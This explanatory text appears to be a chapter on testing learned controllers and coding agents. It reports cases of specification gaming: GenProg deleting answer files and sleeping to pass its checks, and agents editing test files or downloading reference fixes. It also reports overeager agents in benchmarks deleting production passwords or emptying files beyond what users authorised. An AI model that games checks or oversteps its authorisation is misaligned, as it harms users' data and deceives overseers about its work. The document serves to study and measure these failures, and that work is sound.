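A controller can also depend on something that never changes during training. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers changed the poisonous objects every generation so that agents couldn't inherit the answer. Some networks still did well while ignoring almost all their inputs, because food and poison always alternated and an agent could succeed by eating every other object. More trials in the same order would not have revealed this trick, but it stopped working when the researchers randomised the order.

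Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, built a method for training in simulation on the same principle. The designer first chooses a base set of interactions that the robot needs for its task and that the simulation models reasonably well, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands. Everything else is in the simulation only because the program needs some value there. Jakobi varies these unreliable parts so widely from trial to trial that a controller does best by ignoring them. He varies the base set slightly, by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong.

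Each controller's score is its average over several trials. Suppose a trick scores 150 when a simulation artefact is present and 50 when it is absent, while a sound strategy always scores 140. The trick scores higher than the sound strategy if the artefact is present in every trial, but averages only 83 if the artefact appears in a third of them.

The variation has to come between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and his colleagues added the same extra noise to every trial, and controllers evolved that used the noise to score well. These controllers failed badly on the physical robot, where the noise was missing.

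To test the method, Jakobi evolved controllers for a Khepera robot that had to drive down a corridor, pass a light shining from one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulation had no T-junction. When the robot reached the end of a straight corridor, the program moved it to the middle of a second one, facing the wall. Where the wall behind it did not match the real maze, the sensors returned high, low or random readings, depending on the trial. The program also varied the corridor's width from 13 to 23 centimetres and, in each trial, added an error of up to 1 centimetre per second to the wheel speeds. Evolution took about four hours, whereas real driving would have taken more than 17 months. On the physical robot, the evolved network succeeded in all 60 trials, including 20 in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, which was narrower than any in the simulation.

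The second experiment used a camera mounted on an overhead frame that moved it like a small wheeled robot. The camera had to approach a white triangle rather than a white square while lights flashed at different rates. Controllers that other researchers had evolved on the physical machine were about 80 percent reliable in suitable steady light, but failed completely under the flashing lights. Jakobi's simulation made the walls dark and the shapes bright, and gave the floor and ceiling arbitrary brightness values that no controller could rely on. On the real machine, the camera reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials when the triangle was on the right and 97 of 100 when it was on the left.

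These are strong results for a crude simulation. Jakobi doesn't report the same experiments without variation between trials, so the results don't show how much the variation contributed. They also measure only success at the task. A trial with the overhead camera counted as a success if the robot finished close to the triangle, however roughly it had moved on the way.

Reinforcement learning researchers now use a similar technique called domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the program draws new values for quantities such as friction, mass, motor strength and sensor delay, and training favours controllers that perform well on average across episodes. In Jakobi's terms, this mostly varies the base set. Randomising physical constants doesn't by itself deal with features that exist only in the simulation, so the designer still has to find those and make them unreliable.

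Neither method adds a missing harm to the simulation. If the motors never warm up in any version, running ten thousand versions won't reveal overheating. Averaging over versions can also favour a controller that does serious harm in a few of them, as with the rough gait that occasionally broke a leg. The tester should therefore report harm separately for each condition and look at the worst ones. The tester should also include conditions that are new to the controller, such as a floor more slippery than any in training. Lehman suggests using evolutionary search to generate diverse test situations that bring out rare failures.

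### Moving to hardware in stages

Testing on the physical robot can reveal errors that all versions of a simulation share, such as the missing servo model that let QuadraTot's gaits succeed in simulation but fail on the robot. To limit damage, a tester might first run a legged robot while it hangs from a frame, then let it walk slowly on a tether in an empty room. The next stage can add cardboard boxes in place of furniture, followed by tests at full speed. People should come near the robot only after that. At each stage, the tester compares the logged quantities with the simulation's predictions. If the predicted peak torque is 3 newton-metres and the suspended robot reaches 4, it isn't ready to walk.

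Short supervised trials still miss slow wear and unusual situations. They are also expensive, so it makes sense to use the results to guide the optimiser as well as to judge its final product. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, introduce a way of doing this called the transferability approach. Its central idea is a function that takes a description of a controller and returns a score for how well simulation and reality agree about it. Nobody can test every controller on the robot, so the method estimates this function from a few trials:

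1. Run a controller from the simulated population on the physical robot.
2. Measure the disparity between its simulated and real behaviour, such as the difference in distance walked.
3. Use the results so far to predict the disparity of controllers that have not run on the robot.
4. Continue evolution with two objectives, a high simulated score and a low predicted disparity, and return to the first step from time to time.

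Suppose one gait covers 60 centimetres in simulation and 20 on the robot, while another covers 45 in simulation and 42 on the robot. An optimiser that used only the simulated score would select the first. If it also minimised the disparity between simulation and robot, neither gait would beat the other on both objectives, so both would stay in the population and the designer could pick the second.

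In a longer study published the same year, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tried the approach on a small wheeled robot with a navigation task and on a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. In both cases they needed about ten trials on the physical robot to find controllers that worked well on it. Jakobi's method and domain randomisation produce controllers that tolerate the simulator's errors, whereas the transferability approach steers evolution towards behaviour that the simulator predicts correctly.

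A controller can behave the same way in simulation and in reality and still do harm. A gait that slams the robot's feet down equally hard in both has a disparity of zero. The approach helps a tester only if the disparity includes the harm measurements, so that a low simulated impact is likely to mean a low real one. Even then, the optimiser has selected for predicted agreement, so only new trials on the robot can provide independent evidence that simulation and reality agree.

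### Programs that pass their tests

Software can run in its final form from the start, so it avoids some of the problems of simulated robots. In automatic program repair, the score is often the number of tests passed, but the tests can still be incomplete. The repair tool GenProg uses this score, and Lehman and colleagues describe three ways it went wrong.

When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. The tester could have caught this by also checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

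In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers inspected them and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring function gave full marks to every program when the files were missing. Unlike the empty list, deleting the files did damage outside the program, and that damage raised the score. A log of file changes would have shown which program deleted them.

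The third score limited processor time, and GenProg's programs met the limit by sleeping forever. Elapsed time would have been a better measure. Researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the scores or forbidding certain behaviours, but each check they added this way could no longer serve as an independent test.

Coding agents trained by reinforcement learning take comparable shortcuts. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that, before the developers added defences, agents edited the test files in 2.4 to 19.4 percent of cases, read the project's version history in 4.6 to 20.5 percent, and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9 percent. The developers now withhold the tests until grading, undo any edits to them, hide the earlier history and block the downloads.

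### Measuring damage apart from task success

*VeriHarm-Bench* uses two programs, both hidden from the agent, to detect harmful success by coding agents. After the agent finishes, one program checks whether it completed the task and the other checks for a particular harm. In one task, the user asks for a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, and that doesn't append the same text twice if it is run again. An agent met the last requirement by emptying the second file.

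The researchers started with 200 shell-scripting tasks that already had tests. A language model made a small, innocent change to each instruction and wrote a check for a harm that might follow. A coding agent then tried the altered task. If the agent didn't both pass the task's test and cause the harm, the first model revised its proposal, up to five attempts in all. This produced 1,046 tasks, from which the researchers kept the 150 with the highest quality ratings. They then tested four stronger agents that hadn't been used to build the tasks. The table gives percentages of all tasks.

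| Agent | Task completed | Completed with the harm | Completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7 | 72.0 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3 | 56.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3 | 53.7 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3 | 50.7 | 44.7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest task success rate, but it completed the fewest tasks without causing the harm. The rates don't show how often agents do damage in everyday work, because the researchers had searched for tasks that led weaker agents to do it. Human reviewers also judged only 21 of 25 sampled tasks valid. The test can also undercount damage, because each task checks for only one harm in the final state of the files and misses other damage and temporary changes.

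In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) logged actions as well as results. They recorded shell commands and calls to the agents' internal tools, since an agent can edit a file without using the shell. Their benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Each scenario is an ordinary request that an agent can complete without going beyond what the user authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of some production passwords. Three of four agents deleted the passwords.

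Qu and colleagues ran a cautious, a moderate and an overeager scripted agent through each candidate scenario, and kept the scenario only if the overeager agent triggered violations that the cautious one avoided. Someone testing a robot can likewise run a crude gentle controller and a crude harmful one to confirm that the test distinguishes between them.

*SNARE* (2026) used an adaptive search to find scenarios that bring out such behaviour, and 19.51 percent of its benign tasks did so. In one of them, a request to migrate a database, all four agents exposed production passwords. The 19.51 percent rate can't be ranked against the rates in *VeriHarm-Bench* because the two count different harms on different tasks. *SEAM* (2026) does not compare absolute rates across benchmarks for the same reason.

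Agents that operate a whole desktop can do damage in more ways. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists changes to system and network settings, unwanted purchases, and messages or private data sent to the wrong person. Some harms depend on the content the agent handles. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) includes a case where the agent forwards a document containing confidential passwords. In *SEAM*, the agent can recognise a hazard, such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of medicines, only by combining two facts that are harmless separately. A log of changed files would miss all of these harms, so the tester has to write a test that accounts for the meaning of the action.

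### Did the training score reward the damage?

These benchmarks measure how often agents do damage, but not why. The training score may have rewarded the damage, as it did when GenProg's program deleted the answer files. The score may instead have neither rewarded nor penalized the damage, or the agent may have misjudged what the user wanted.

The emptied file looks like a case of indifference, because a script that checked whether the text was already there would have passed the same task test. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) calls a point a "silent fork" when the agent's possible actions there differ in how proportionate they are but all lead to the same outcome. If the reward depends only on the outcome, every action at that point has the same value and training does not favour the modest one. The paper applies this to agents that take more precautions than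 a task needs, but the same argument applies to an agent that deletes more than it needs to. But if emptying the file makes the script easier to get right, the agent will pass more often by doing so, and the score does reward the damage.

Other results point towards misjudgement and loose permissions. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in different agent products and found that its rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent. Across models, the rates were 0.2 to 4.5 percent in a product that asks before continuing and 5.4 to 27.7 percent in three more permissive products. Sonnet's training was the same in each product, so it can't explain the differences between them, although it may have produced the underlying tendency. Qu and colleagues treat overeager actions as a separate problem from reward hacking.

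To find out what a score caused, a researcher has to change the score and keep the rest of the training the same. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) comes close to this for cheating on tests. The researchers trained two models by reinforcement learning, once on ordinary coding tasks and once on tasks that rewarded cheating. They then gave the models programming problems whose tests conflicted with the instructions. On one set of these problems, the models cheated on 0.5 and 6.4 percent after ordinary training, and on 52 and 13 percent after training that rewarded cheating. On a second set, ordinary training reduced cheating in both models. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks therefore doesn't have to produce much cheating, but rewarding cheating can produce a great deal. The experiment measured cheating on tests, not damage to a user's files.

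A designer can stop a test-based score from rewarding all passing solutions equally by also comparing them with each other. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes graders that do this during reinforcement learning, judging the quality and behaviour of each solution against others in its group. Xiaomi reports that this steers the model towards shorter solutions. For the larger of its two models, grading took up 12.7 percent of the cost of reinforcement learning. A shorter solution isn't necessarily less harmful, because a single line of code can empty a file. The graders' verdicts are also part of the training score, so a tester would still need an independent measure of damage.

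### What a clean result supports

Suppose the tester has followed all these steps and found no harm in n independent trials. The harm may still be possible but too rare to have appeared. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 59 trials show no harm, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is 4.95 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 299 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes 2,995. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), an audit of automatic graders, found no losses among 59 patches and concluded that it could not rule out a risk of 3 percent. Ruling that out would have taken 99 patches without a loss. The 59 patches also came from only 25 tasks. If patches for the same task tend to fail together, they could provide as little evidence as 25 independent trials, which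 would raise the limit to 11 percent.

Jakobi's 60 successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 4.9 percent. At that rate, a robot making 100 such runs a day would fail almost five times daily. That might be acceptable if a failure means a wrong turn in a maze, but not if it means a collision with a person.

The limit applies only to the harm the tester measured, in the version of the controller tested, under conditions like those of the trials. *SABER* (2026), which judges coding agents by both their actions and the state of the project afterwards, runs them in isolated test environments. Its developers acknowledge that these don't fully reproduce systems with many users, cloud permissions or long-running services. More trials in the same environment would lower p but provide no evidence about those systems.

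Even a small change in conditions can affect an agent's behaviour. When the instructions in Qu and colleagues' scenarios stated what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code took no unauthorised actions. When the researchers removed only that statement, the rate rose to 17.1 percent. The first result was a good reason to trust the agent with users who spell out the limits of a task, but few users do.
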